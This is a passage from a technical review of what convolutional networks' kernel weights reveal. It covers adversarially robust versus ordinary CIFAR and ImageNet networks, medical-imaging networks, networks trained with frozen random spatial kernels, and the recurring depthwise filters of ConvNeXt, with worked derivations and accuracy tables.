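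Weight scale is another uncontrolled difference. Wei, Zhao and Li (2023), in *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters*, calculated the average weight of each filter in four architectures trained on CIFAR-10. The averages were less spread out in robust networks than in ordinary ones. But with batch normalisation, halving every weight would also halve this spread without changing the network's function. H has a similar weakness, since rescaling individual channels can change it.

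To explain the difference, Wei and colleagues approximate the adversarial loss as the ordinary loss plus a penalty on its sensitivity to the pixels:

L_adv ≈ L + αε‖∂L/∂x‖

Here α sets how much the altered images count. The penalty changes the gradient at each training step, so the weights end up different. But almost any added term would change the weights, and the formula doesn't predict more varied slices.

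Wei and colleagues also cite earlier work in which adversarial training made weights sparse and low-rank, which seems to contradict the 2022 result. The two results can both hold because rank and H measure different things. If 512 full kernels are multiples of one kernel made of random slices, the layer has rank 1 but H is close to its maximum. If every slice is a multiple of one 3×3 grid, with independent multipliers, H is 0 but the rank can be 512. Weight sparsity also differs from S, since a slice with one large weight and eight zeros is mostly zeros but does not count towards S. Low rank is harder to reconcile with orthogonality, because kernels confined to few dimensions can't all be close to right angles to each other.

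Finally, pairing doesn't control which slice acts on which channel, and S, H and D would not reveal a difference in that arrangement.

### From a difference to a cause

The paired study supports the claim that robust and ordinary CIFAR networks have different slices, but the ImageNet results are evidence against the idea that slice statistics predict robustness. The robust ImageNet networks classify 30.8% of attacked images correctly and ordinary networks typically almost none, yet the shift between their slices is only 0.01. The difference could be larger in the first layers, which the comparison omits. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that good slice statistics are "not a sufficient criterion" for robustness, since ordinary ImageNet networks have them too.

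A fairer test of whether H predicts robustness would take robust networks with the same architecture and training images, and check whether those with higher H withstand more attacks. RobustBench already publishes the accuracies needed. Group averages aren't enough, because two groups can differ in both H and robustness even if these measures are unrelated within each group.

It is harder to establish whether diverse slices cause robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper suspect that adversarial training is a harder task and therefore uses capacity that would otherwise go unused. If so, adversarial training produces both the robustness and the diversity, and making slices more diverse by other means might not make a network more robust. The ordinary ImageNet networks fit this explanation, since they learned diverse slices from a demanding task without becoming robust.

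To test for a cause, researchers have to change the slices directly. Lukasik, Gavrikov and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Native CNN Robustness with Filter Frequency Regularization*, did this by writing each slice as a weighted sum of fixed cosine patterns. For a 3×3 slice there are nine, and before scaling, the pattern with indices i and j is:

V_{i,j}(m, n) = cos(πi(m + ½)/3) · cos(πj(n + ½)/3), with i, j, m and n each running over 0, 1 and 2

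V_{0,0} is uniform. V_{0,1} has rows (0.87, 0, −0.87), a negative multiple of the edge slice E, and V_{0,2} has rows (0.5, −1, 0.5), a finer pattern. Lukasik and colleagues trained an EfficientNet-B0 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary and adversarial training, and found that the adversarially trained network relied more on coarse patterns in its early layers. They then penalised fine patterns during training, without using attacked images. The resulting networks were more robust to weak attacks and to other changes such as noise and blur.

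This experiment is the best evidence that a property of slices can affect robustness, but that property is smoothness rather than diversity. Penalising some of the nine patterns probably lowers H, because it concentrates the variance in the others. The input channels also adapt to the penalty during training, so the experiment shows the penalty's effect on the whole network, not the effect of the slices alone. The paper cites a method that gained robustness by amplifying high frequencies during adversarial training, so greater smoothness does not always improve robustness.

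The two studies also differ on depth. The paired comparison found large differences in the deepest CIFAR layers, but Lukasik and colleagues saw no marked difference in the deeper layers of EfficientNet-B0. One possible reason is that EfficientNet-B0's spatial layers are mostly depthwise. Another is that the average strength of nine fixed patterns is a different measure from D, which compares whole distributions.

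### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Random slices have nearly the highest possible H, so networks that keep their random slices are useful for testing diversity. Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025) found in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* that such networks resist weak attacks better than fully trained ones, but the advantage disappears with adversarial training.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) includes the control missing from the 2022 pairing. It compares ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different attack limits ε but the same weight decay. Larger limits made the input gradients sparser, meaning the loss depended strongly on fewer pixels. In separate runs, neither changing the weight decay nor adversarial training with a limit on the total squared change, instead of on each pixel, had this effect.

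Sparse gradients don't contradict the lower S of robust networks, because an input gradient depends on how slices combine across every layer. The study doesn't measure slices, so calculating S, H and O for the same series would show whether they change steadily with ε when weight decay stays fixed. *GRAPE* (2026) also measures activations rather than weights. It counts how many independent directions each block's activations use under attack, and enlarges the network where capacity seems short. Neither study confirms or overturns the 2022 result, which is still good evidence of a difference on CIFAR but weak evidence of a cause.

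### Medical-imaging networks

Medical networks were among the clearest outliers in the original database. Their PCA coefficients formed sharp spikes, which Gavrikov and Keuper attributed to degenerated layers. In *Does Medical Imaging learn different Convolution Filters?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022), they examined the 16 medical networks individually and found a narrower explanation.

The distinctive spikes came from CompNet, a group of three networks that outline the brain in MRI scans. Some CompNet layers contain slices whose weights take roughly two values. Nine weights with two possible values allow only 2⁹ = 512 different slices, so the coefficients pile up at a few points. CompNet also makes up a large share of the medical pool because it has many convolutions. The researchers suspect that the unusual slices belong to the last part of the network, which processes the combined outputs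 of two earlier branches, but the code was too tangled for them to confirm this.

A ResNet-50 trained on chest x-rays was unusual in a different way, with about 99% of its slices close to zero. Gavrikov and Keuper had no access to its training images and couldn't check whether it worked properly.

They then compared medical networks with others of the same architecture. For UNet, which marks regions in an image, the slices of a network trained on cars differed only slightly from those of the medical network, but the slices of one trained on seismic data differed strikingly. DenseNet-121 classifiers trained on chest x-rays differed slightly from one trained on ImageNet. The most noticeable shift for this architecture involved another chest x-ray network, trained on a pneumonia dataset. Image type therefore doesn't explain the largest DenseNet shift, though the seismic result suggests that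 it can matter.

Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that medical networks do not learn fundamentally different slices, but the evidence supports only the weaker claim that most of the original outliers came from particular networks and not from medical images in general. They call the remaining shifts insignificant but report no significance test, and they recommend a larger sample. Showing that two groups are equivalent would also require deciding how large a shift matters and measuring how much D varies when the same network is retrained on the same images.

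Even identical pools wouldn't show that the networks detect the same things. Slice E, for example, could mark the edge of a lung in a chest x-ray network and the edge of an animal's fur in an animal classifier.

The pools also omit most of DenseNet-121's convolution weights. Its 3×3 slices contain about 2.1 million weights, while its pointwise layers contain about 4.7 million. Two DenseNet-121 networks could have identical 3×3 slices and still differ in more than two thirds of their convolution weights.

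## Networks trained with random, frozen spatial kernels

In their survey, Gavrikov and Keuper found much the same mix of slices in networks built for different purposes, which led them to ask whether networks need to learn their slices at all. In *Rethinking 1×1 Convolutions* (2023), later revised as *The Power of Linear Combinations*, they set every spatial weight to a random value, froze it and trained only the rest of the network. Many of these networks performed nearly as well as ordinary ones, and a few did better.

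### A pointwise layer can rebuild the slices before it

Their explanation rests on a short lemma. Suppose a spatial layer produces M channels Z_m, and a pointwise layer comes directly after it, with weight p_{o,m} from channel m to output o:

Z_m = Σ_i W_{m,i} * X_i

Y_o = Σ_m p_{o,m} · Z_m

Convolution is linear. Multiplying a slice by a number multiplies its output by the same number, and adding two slices that act on the same channel adds their outputs. If we substitute the first formula into the second, we can therefore swap the order of the sums:

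Y_o = Σ_m p_{o,m} · (Σ_i W_{m,i} * X_i) = Σ_i (Σ_m p_{o,m} · W_{m,i}) * X_i

The last bracket is a k×k grid for each pair of o and i. The two layers therefore equal one spatial layer whose slices are weighted sums of the originals:

U_{o,i} = Σ_m p_{o,m} · W_{m,i}

Each multiplier p_{o,m} applies to a whole full kernel, not to its slices separately.

*Few Sample Knowledge Distillation for Efficient Network Compression* (2018) had already proved that a convolution can absorb a pointwise layer after it if there is no activation function between them. *Parallel Layer Normalization for Universal Approximation* (2025) also covers a pointwise layer before the convolution, as in the InceptionV1 bottlenecks. If K_δ is the convolution's weight matrix at grid position δ, absorbing a pointwise layer with matrix Q before it and one with matrix P after it changes K_δ to PK_δQ.

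For a small example, take one input channel and slices with a single row of three weights. Let the random slices be (2, −1, 2), (−1, 3, −1) and (1, −2, 2), and let the pointwise layer multiply their outputs by −1, 1 and 2:

−1 · (2, −1, 2) + 1 · (−1, 3, −1) + 2 · (1, −2, 2) = (−1, 0, 1)

This is one row of the edge slice E. On the input (0.1, 0.5, 0.9), the random slices give 1.5, 0.5 and 0.9, and the pointwise layer turns these into −1.5 + 0.5 + 1.8 = 0.8, which is the right input value minus the left. A second output channel with multipliers 0.8, 0.6 and 0 would have the slice (1, 1, 1), a blur. Because the three random slices are linearly independent, the pointwise layer can combine them into any row of three weights.

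Building every possible 3×3 slice in this way takes nine independent random slices. With several input channels it takes more, because the multipliers act on full kernels. A full kernel with 16 input channels has 144 weights, so guaranteeing that the pointwise layer can build any target takes 144 random full kernels.

### Accuracy with frozen kernels

Gavrikov and Keuper first trained eight standard networks on CIFAR-10. ResNet-50, ResNet-101, Wide-ResNet-50x2 and MobileNetV2, which have pointwise layers after their spatial ones, lost only 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points when the spatial weights stayed random. The other four, all ResNets without such layers in their main path, lost at least 16 points.

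The losses on ImageNet were larger:

| Network | Learned slices | Frozen random slices | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50 | 79.81% | 76.60% | 3.21 |
| Wide-ResNet-50x2 | 80.09% | 76.70% | 3.39 |
| ResNet-50d | 79.78% | 75.66% | 4.12 |
| ResNet-50 | 79.50% | 74.45% | 5.05 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.69% | 66.34% | 5.35 |
| MobileNetV3 | 76.60% | 68.41% | 8.19 |
| ResNet-18 | 71.88% | 36.54% | 35.34 |

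Each figure comes from a single run. The paper also gives identical top-1 and top-5 accuracies for the frozen ResNeXt-50 and the ordinary MobileNetV3, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Those two networks have the smallest and largest losses among the six with pointwise layers.

ResNet-18 is the only network in the table without pointwise layers after its spatial ones, but freezing those spatial layers also leaves only about 6% of its weights trainable, most of them in the final classifier. ResNet-50 keeps more than half. Some of the 35-point loss may be due to ResNet-18's small share of trainable weights.

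Gavrikov and Keuper ran a cleaner test on a modified ResNet-20. They replaced each spatial layer with a wider one followed directly by a pointwise layer, with no normalisation or ReLU in between, so the lemma holds exactly. An expansion factor E sets how many random full kernels the spatial layer has for each output channel of the pair. Frozen and learned versions were about equally accurate at E = 8, and the frozen ones were more accurate at larger E. At E = 128, the frozen network reached 91.89% on CIFAR-10, which *The Power of Linear Combinations* compares with 91.60% for the ordinary network. In the first version of the paper, the equally expanded network with learned slices reached 91.39% ± 0.29. The frozen network's lead is small and requires 38.4 million weights, of which 4.2 million are trained.

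The break-even point is close to what counting weights would suggest. A layer with 16 input and 16 output channels has 16E random full kernels and needs 144 to build any target kernel, which requires E = 9. At E = 1, its 16 random full kernels span only a ninth of the required dimensions.

Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that frozen networks overfit less because they can't learn arbitrary patterns. In a layer with E above 9, however, a frozen network can represent any pattern. If freezing still reduces overfitting there, it must be because training reaches some patterns more easily than others.

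The random weights don't have to differ between layers. The E = 128 network reached 91.58% accuracy when all its spatial layers took their weights from the same random tensor, and 91.92% when that tensor was one sixteenth as long and repeated where necessary.

### Which fixed slices work

Cazenavette and colleagues separated spatial filtering from channel mixing by rebuilding ResNets with depthwise and pointwise layers, using nine depthwise slices per input channel. Networks that learned only the pointwise weights came close to fully trained ones on CIFAR and ImageNet, and the gap closed as the networks became wider. Networks that learned only the spatial weights did far worse, although they also had far fewer weights to train. They found the same pattern in ConvMixer, which has separate depthwise and pointwise layers by design. Networks with frozen random slices could even restore images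 whose pixels had been scrambled in a fixed order, a task that seems to depend on position.

Some fixed slices work poorly. Accuracy dropped considerably when every input channel received the same nine random slices, and it dropped further with box slices, whose weights are all equal. Networks with identity slices, which copy their input without mixing neighbouring positions, failed almost completely.

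Zheng, Li and Lucey (2024), in *Convolutional Initialization for Data-Efficient Vision Transformers*, explain the success of random slices by combining the lemma with redundancy among channels. Suppose a depthwise layer has D input channels, but all of them are weighted sums of only k distinct maps z_j, so that X_i = Σ_j a_{j,i} · z_j. With one slice H_i per channel and pointwise weights w_i, an output channel is:

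Y = Σ_i w_i · (H_i * X_i) = Σ_j (Σ_i w_i · a_{j,i} · H_i) * z_j

Each distinct map therefore passes through its own weighted sum of all D slices. Choosing k slices of size f×f freely requires setting k · f² numbers with D multipliers, so Zheng and colleagues require D > k · f². With 512 channels and 3×3 slices, this allows up to 56 distinct maps. Wider networks have more multipliers, which is consistent with the shrinking gap.

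If this account is right, the slices need to be varied enough, but not necessarily random. Zheng and colleagues tested slices with a single nonzero weight at a random position, which shift a channel by a pixel or so. These did about as well as learned slices in a ConvMixer. Box slices did worse, as the account predicts, because they are all identical. *Structured Initialization for Attention in Vision Transformers* (2024) reports the same ranking, and a smaller gap between learned and fixed slices when the number of channels doubles.

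However, the account leaves out activation functions, normalisation and skip connections. It also doesn't explain why Cazenavette and colleagues' networks performed worse when every channel used the same nine random slices. Nine linearly independent slices can combine to form any 3×3 slice, whether or not other channels use the same nine, so the drop in performance must come from how training proceeds or from something the derivation omits.

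### Larger kernels

The gap between frozen and learned slices grows with slice size. Gavrikov and Keuper tested 5×5, 7×7 and 9×9 slices in the modified ResNet-20. A large enough expansion closed the gap for 5×5 and 7×7 slices, but in the first version of the paper, the gap remained for 9×9 slices at E = 128. By the same count as before, E = 81 is enough to build any 9×9 full kernel in a layer with equal numbers of input and output channels. The frozen network could therefore represent the learned kernels, but training did not find equally good ones.

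Gavrikov and Keuper report that the weights in learned 3×3 and 5×5 slices have about the same variance at every position, while in larger slices the variance is highest at the centre and low near the edges. Independent random weights have equal variance at every position, and so do their typical weighted sums. To build a slice that fades towards its edges, the pointwise layer therefore needs multipliers that make dozens of outer weights cancel.

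*Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters* (2022) supports this explanation with results from a ConvMixer with 9×9 slices, trained on ImageNet for ten epochs. The network reached 54.5% accuracy with learned slices and 47.4% with frozen slices drawn from a uniform distribution. Accuracy rose to 53.4% when the frozen random slices had the variances and correlations between positions found in a trained network. This recovered 6.0 points of the 7.1-point gap without copying any individual slice.

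### The same function stored as different slices

The lemma also works in reverse. *Network Decoupling* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2018) proved that any standard k×k layer equals a sum of at most k² depthwise layers, each followed by a pointwise one. For a given input channel, the slices to all the outputs can be written as the rows of a matrix. With 3×3 slices, this matrix has nine columns, so its rank is at most nine, and singular value decomposition gives at most nine grids whose weighted sums reproduce every slice exactly. The grids become the depthwise slices for that channel, and the weights go into the pointwise layers.

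Guo and colleagues kept only the most important grids to make networks faster. In nearly all layers of VGG16, four grids per channel accounted for over 90% of the sum of the squared weights. However, any nine linearly independent grids, including random ones, can reproduce the weights exactly.

A trained layer with 512 input and 512 output channels has 262,144 learned 3×3 slices. The same function can be computed with 4,608 random slices, nine for each input channel, followed by a pointwise layer with 2,359,296 learned weights. A survey of 3×3 slices would show edges and blurs in the first version and noise in the second. If it skipped pointwise layers, as *CNN Filter DB* does, it would leave out everything the second version had learned.

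Pooled slice statistics therefore depend on how a layer is parameterised as well as on what it computes. The frozen networks show that this can happen in practice. The spatial layers of the 91.89% network have the same filter variance entropy H as random numbers, so they would count as degenerated under the survey's criteria. Two networks trained for different tasks could also take their slices from the same random tensor, and the shift D between them would then be zero.

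Gavrikov and Keuper avoided this problem by folding the pointwise weights into the slices before measuring the frozen networks' entropy. In the first layer, the folded slices were almost random at E = 1 and became more structured as E grew, but even at E = 128 they were more diverse than those of ordinary networks. A shortage of random kernels can't explain this remaining difference. The first layer has three input channels and therefore 27 weights per full kernel, so 32 random full kernels (E = 2) are enough to build any kernel an ordinary network might learn.

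The folded slices can also be used to test whether diversity makes networks more robust. The first version of the paper reports that robustness to a weak attack followed much the same trend as accuracy, with the frozen networks improving as E increased. But *The Power of Linear Combinations* reports that at expansions of 16 and 32 the frozen networks were more diverse than the baseline and slightly less robust. Cazenavette and colleagues found that smoothing frozen random slices improved accuracy under their strongest attack by over 25% (relative) without reducing accuracy on normal images. Smoothing makes slices less varied by removing fine patterns, so this result and the one at expansions of 16 and 32 are both evidence against diversity as the cause of robustness.

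Some current work that pools slices does not have the factoring problem. *Persistent Entropy as a Detector of Phase Transitions* (2026) combines the second-layer slices of 60 small networks into a cloud of 122,880 points in nine dimensions and tracks the cloud's shape during training. These networks avoid the factoring problem because they have ReLU and pooling between their two convolutions and no pointwise layers to fold in. However, the cloud still does not record which channels each slice belongs to.

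### ReLU and normalisation between the layers

The exact equivalence requires a linear connection between the spatial and pointwise layers, and most unmodified networks don't have one. In ResNet-50, batch normalisation and ReLU come between the 3×3 and pointwise convolutions. After training, normalisation only scales and shifts each channel, so it is ReLU that prevents the equivalence.

The three random slices from the earlier example show why. On the input (0, 1, 0), a thin bright line, they give −1, 3 and −2. Without ReLU, the multipliers −1, 1 and 2 turn these into 1 + 3 − 4 = 0, as an edge slice should. With ReLU, the outputs become 0, 3 and 0, and the same multipliers give 3. The combination responds strongly to a line, and no single slice describes what it does.

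The small number of kernels is a second obstacle to reconstruction. In the last stage of ResNet-50, each 3×3 layer has 512 full kernels of 4,608 weights. Even without ReLU, 512 random full kernels would span only a ninth of the 4,608 dimensions, so the pointwise layer after them couldn't rebuild most learned kernels. The small accuracy losses on CIFAR-10 therefore don't show that the frozen ResNet-50 reconstructed the slices an ordinary one learns. The pointwise layers on both sides probably adapted to the random slices instead.

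Learned slices also outperformed frozen random ones in every unmodified ImageNet network in the table. However, random values may be a poor choice for fixed slices. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) reports that a network limited to eight frozen shapes, taken from trained depthwise networks, matched its fully trained version on ImageNet.

A fully random network can also resemble a trained one on some measures. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared small networks with scans of activity in V1, the first area of the visual cortex, and an untrained network matched the scans better than one trained with backpropagation. The trained network's first-layer kernels were only slightly more like Gabor filters, scoring 1.99 against 1.73, with a spread of about 0.5 in each. The comparison with brain activity does not measure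 how well either network can recognise objects.

### Do late layers need spatial layout?

If networks can work without learned slices, some layers may not need spatial information at all. In 2014, *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* reported that scrambling the positions of activations harmed classification less in higher layers than in the first. In *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information* (2020), Fan, Xian and colleagues scrambled positions during training as well. They randomly rearranged the activations within every channel before each of the last convolutions, with a new arrangement at each step. A slice in such a layer can't learn to compare left with right because the shuffling destroys the spatial order of its inputs.

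On CIFAR-100, a VGG-16 normally reached 74.10% accuracy. Scrambling the spatial layout in the last 30% of its layers during both training and testing gave 74.07%, and scrambling it in the last 54% gave 71.44%. Scrambling it in the last 77% reduced accuracy to 57.05%. The last layers may have had little spatial layout to scramble, since the usual VGG design reduces a 32×32 image to 2×2 positions before the last group of convolutions.

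On ImageNet, Fan and colleagues scrambled a smaller share of the network, only the last 2% to 8% of layers. This lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 by about one point and slightly improved that of VGG-16. They also replaced the last 10% of layers in a ResNet-152 with fully connected ones that receive only each channel's average, which lowered accuracy by 0.73 points. Scrambling had a larger effect on object detection. Scrambling the last layer of the main network lowered the detection score from 50% to 34% and doubled the share of predictions with the right class but a poorly placed box, from 14.2% to 28.4%.

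A classifier can therefore learn to ignore spatial layout in its late layers, but one trained normally still uses it. When Fan and colleagues scrambled positions in the last 30% of an ordinary VGG-16's layers only at test time, accuracy fell from 74.10% to 23.49%. The shapes of its late slices therefore affect what it computes, even though another network could perform as well without them.

Fan and colleagues also shuffled the order of the channels entering the same layers, while keeping the positions fixed. This has the same effect as moving the slices to the wrong channels, as in the hand-worked exchange, and leaves every pooled slice statistic unchanged. Accuracy fell to 1.04%, about chance for 100 classes.

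## Depthwise networks and their eight recurring kernels

A depthwise layer has only one slice for each input channel, which makes its slices easier to interpret than those of a standard layer. Babaiee and colleagues have studied them mainly in ConvNeXt, a 2022 family of image classifiers whose depthwise slices are 7×7 grids. They claim that most of a network's thousands of trained slices are close to copies of eight slices, at every depth and regardless of the training images. A copy's weights may all be multiplied by the same factor and shifted by the same constant.

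### One slice per channel

A depthwise layer followed by a pointwise layer computes

Y_o = Σ_j V_{o,j} · (K_j * X_j)

where K_j is the slice for input channel j and V_{o,j} is the pointwise weight from channel j to output o. Every output receives the same map K_j * X_j, multiplied by a number. If K_j is the edge slice E, all the outputs receive left-to-right differences in channel j.

Having one slice per channel also rules out most channel mixing. This matters in ConvNeXt, because no nonlinearity separates the pointwise layer at the end of one block from the depthwise layer at the start of the next. Take the earlier pair of slices, a with rows (−1, 0, 1) acting on X_1 and b with rows (1, 2, 1) acting on X_2, and rotate the two channels by 45 degrees. Since X_1 = (X_1′ + X_2′)/√2, the first output becomes:

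a * X_1 = (a * X_1′ + a * X_2′)/√2

A depthwise layer needs a multiple of a on both new channels to supply this, and a multiple of b on both to supply b * X_2. It has only one slice per channel, so it can't supply both.

The same holds for any number of channels. At each grid position δ, the depthwise weights form a diagonal matrix D_δ with entries K_j(δ). Suppose invertible matrices P and Q mix the channels before and after the layer, and the layer stays depthwise, so that D′_δ = Q D_δ P is also diagonal at every position. Choose a weighted sum S of the matrices D_δ that has no zeros on its diagonal, and let S′ = QSP. Then:

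D′_δ S′⁻¹ = Q (D_δ S⁻¹) Q⁻¹

The diagonal matrices D′_δ S′⁻¹ and D_δ S⁻¹ therefore have the same eigenvalues, which are their diagonal entries. Each entry is one slice's weight at δ divided by a fixed weighted sum of that slice's weights, so the entries for all positions determine the slice's shape. Mixing can reorder slices, rescale them or reverse their signs, but it can't create new shapes. A histogram of depthwise shapes is therefore more meaningful than one for a standard layer at a linear interface, as long as it counts K and −K as the same shape.

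The input channels are still learned, however. *Depthwise Convolution is All You Need for Learning Multiple Visual Domains* (2019) examined them in a ResNet-26 with depthwise separable layers, using network dissection, which compares a channel's activations with labelled visual concepts. Depthwise channels 18 to 22 layers into the network matched parts and whole objects. A single small slice can't detect an object from brightness, so most of that information must already be in its input channel. The pointwise channels matched only textures. This is a little surprising, since a depthwise channel is a spatially filtered copy of one earlier channel, but comparing texture on two sides of a position could pick out some parts.

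Neighbouring weights in a deep kernel also apply to positions that are many pixels apart in the image. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, the version that Babaiee and colleagues use most, first reduces the image to one position for every 4×4 pixels and then halves the width and height three times. Neighbouring activations in the last stage are therefore 32 pixels apart, and for a standard 224-pixel image the whole map is 7×7, the same size as the kernel slice. A "Gaussian derivative" at that depth subtracts a learned feature on one side from the same feature on the other, perhaps across much of the image, so the name describes the operation but doesn't identify what the channel detects.

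### Clusters of similar shapes

The research began with *Unveiling the Unseen*, a 2024 conference paper by the same group. They used an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it, to reduce each slice to a single number, then clustered the slices. According to Babaiee and colleagues' summary, over 90% of the slices in ConvNeXt models and over 95% in ConvNeXt V2 models belonged to clusters related to Gaussians.

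A Gaussian slice is a round blob that fades outward from its centre. Its first derivative is a smooth edge slice, positive on one side and negative on the other. Subtracting a wide Gaussian from a narrow one gives a difference of Gaussians, with a positive centre and a negative surround.

Babaiee and colleagues note that these clusters allow an unlimited range of widths and noise, so membership does not show how closely a slice follows a formula. In *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, Trockman, Willmott and Kolter had already observed a more general pattern in the depthwise slices of ConvMixers and ConvNeXts. Most slices have their largest weights near the centre, and neighbouring weights are correlated. Many slices with these properties would look roughly like a blob or a smooth edge. The 90% and 95% figures are therefore good evidence that depthwise slices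 are orderly, but weaker evidence that they converge to particular functions.

### Moving slices to another network

Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues proposed in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2024) that some sets of slices work for visual data in general, and that depthwise networks tend towards them regardless of dataset, task or architecture. To test this, they repeated a 2014 experiment in which Yosinski and colleagues trained one network on man-made objects, moved its first n layers to a second network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on natural objects.

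In 2014, Yosinski and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they transferred more layers from one network to another. They attributed the drop to both specialisation and the mutual adaptation of neighbouring layers, and found that either could dominate, depending on where they split the network. Many researchers, though, concluded from the result that deep layers become specialised for their task.

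Babaiee and colleagues moved only the depthwise slices of a ConvNeXt Tiny and trained everything else on the natural objects. They reported these accuracies:

| Depthwise slices in the new network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned normally | 86.9% |
| Transferred from the man-made network and frozen | 86.9% |
| The same, but shuffled across layers | 86.2% |
| Only those of the first three layers, repeated throughout | 86.9% |

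The last row shows that repeating the 288 slices from the first three layers of ConvNeXt Tiny to fill all 6,624 places did not measurably reduce performance.

The experiment restricts the network much less than the original did, though. Yosinski and colleagues froze whole layers, including the weights that combine channels. The depthwise slices make up only about 1% of ConvNeXt Tiny's weights, so the new network could still learn nearly all the others. The two results are compatible, because deep slices can be reusable even if deep layers as a whole are specialised.

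The shuffled run also differs from the exchange of slices in the hand-worked example. In that example, the rest of the network was already trained, and moving a slice to a different channel ruined the output. In the shuffled run, the pointwise layers began training after the shuffle, so no channel yet had a meaning that the new slice could disturb. Even the ordinary transfer separates slices from their original channels, since the order of channels is arbitrary in each network. The experiment therefore tests whether a network can learn useful channels around given shapes, not whether slices are interchangeable in a trained network.

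Babaiee and colleagues describe the 0.7-point drop after shuffling as insignificant. For ConvNeXt V2 Tiny on the full ImageNet task, *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* reports standard deviations below 0.1 points between repeated runs. If the variation here is similar, the drop is probably a real, though small, effect of giving layers the wrong mix of shapes. Layers do learn different mixes in at least one other network, a four-layer ConvMixer in which Cazenavette and colleagues saw a different distribution of spatial frequencies in each layer.

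To compare more closely with the 2014 experiment, Babaiee and colleagues also moved all 49 convolution layers of a ResNet-50, including the pointwise ones. The new network retained 92.5% of its original accuracy, which would be a drop from 80% to 74%, for example. Smaller ResNets retained much less, close to the 2014 network, even though they also have skip connections. Larger, more accurate networks seem to learn features that transfer better. The researchers then reversed the procedure in a ResNet-18, freezing the late layers and training the early ones. By the reasoning usually applied to the 2014 experiment, the results would imply that early layers are specialised and late ones general. This is a good argument against equating a drop in accuracy with specialisation, but it applies equally to the claim that no drop means generality.

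### Transfer between datasets

The same study trained ConvNeXt Femto, a small ConvNeXt with about 2,200 depthwise slices, on six datasets and transferred the slices between every pair of datasets. The fair baseline is a network given frozen slices from an earlier network trained on the same dataset, because transferred slices have already had a full round of training.

On Oxford Pets, which has about 4,000 training images of cat and dog breeds, normal training gave 36.3% accuracy and the baseline gave 52.4%. The researchers compared other sources with this baseline:

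| Source of the frozen slices | Training images | Accuracy on Pets |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.2 million | 56.0% |
| Food-101 | 75,000 | 61.9% |
| Sketch | 50,000 | 63.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 56.8% |
| STL-10 | 5,000 | 60.0% |
| Pets | 4,000 | 52.4% |
| Flowers | 2,000 | 45.2% |

Depthwise slices learned from photographs of food work better on pets than slices learned from pets, which is hard to explain if slices are specific to their subject. Babaiee and colleagues conclude that filters from larger datasets consistently do better. This holds only roughly on Pets, where ImageNet, by far the largest source dataset, ranks behind four smaller ones.

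The baseline's 16-point gain over normal training can't be due to knowledge from elsewhere, because the slices came from the same 4,000 pictures. The network may benefit from starting with well-formed slices, or from having fewer weights to fit to a small dataset. A run with frozen random slices would help to separate these explanations, but the study doesn't include one.

In transfers between architectures, when the source had more slices than Femto needed, the researchers stacked all its slices in order and took them from the beginning. ConvNeXt Tiny has 6,624 slices and Femto about 2,200, so Femto's deepest layers received slices from the middle of Tiny, and no slices from Tiny's last stage were used. Accuracy on Pets was still 67.0%, better than with ImageNet slices from Femto itself. Slices from HorNet, whose blocks work quite differently, gave between 58.8% and 63.3%. These results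 support transfer between architectures, but they don't show whether slices from the last layers of one network suit the last layers of another.

### What the pointwise layers contribute

Babaiee and colleagues then transferred the pointwise weights instead and let the network learn new slices. Accuracy fell even when source and target were the same dataset, from 87.6% to 63.6% on Food-101 and from 66.0% to 57.0% on Flowers. They report a drop on every dataset, but their figure for Pets is 43.6%, which is higher than the 36.3% from normal training.

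They avoid concluding that pointwise layers are specialised, because specialisation wouldn't explain a failure on the original dataset. The new slices were also noisier than usual, which suggests that good ones were hard to learn. They attribute this to the co-adaptation between layers that Yosinski and colleagues described.

The difference in the number of trainable weights could explain much of the asymmetry. About 99% of the weights can adapt when the slices are frozen, compared with only a small fraction when the pointwise layers are frozen. Frozen pointwise weights also fix how the network uses each channel, so every new slice has to suit its channel. The drop is therefore indirect evidence that the match between slice and channel matters after training, even in depthwise networks. The successful transfers show that slices are reusable when the pointwise layers can adapt to them, but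 not that the slices would work as well without this adaptation.

### Reducing thousands of slices to eight

The 2025 study looked for the smallest set of shapes that could replace all the others. Babaiee and colleagues collected the 7×7 slices of many trained networks, subtracted each slice's mean and scaled the result to length 1. They trained an autoencoder to compress each slice to a single number between 0 and 1, then decoded 50 evenly spaced numbers to get 50 candidate slices.

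To replace a trained slice y, they tried every candidate f and chose the factor a and constant b that brought af + b closest to y. With f centred and scaled to length 1, the best values are simple:

a = Σ_p f(p) · y(p), and b = the mean of y

They kept the candidate with the smallest remaining distance. For ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, they then repeatedly removed the candidate whose loss reduced accuracy least. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about eight remained. A second search among the ten best candidates and 40 new ones close to them produced the final eight.

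The researchers tested the eight on other networks without any retraining:

| Network | Trained slices | Original accuracy | 50 candidates | 10 evenly spaced candidates | The chosen eight | Eight random slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Pico | 2,944 | 80.3% | 75.0% | 23.4% | 73.1% | 0.11% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 75.4% | 1.0% | 76.7% | 0.10% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 82.8% | 0.09% |
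| HorNet Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3% | 79.4% | 66.3% | 76.0% | 0.96% |

This is the strongest evidence in the series because the pointwise layers could not adapt and each new slice acted on the same channel as the one it replaced. The largest network lost only 3.5 points, so for most of what it computes, two fitted numbers and a choice among eight shapes can replace the 49 weights of a slice.

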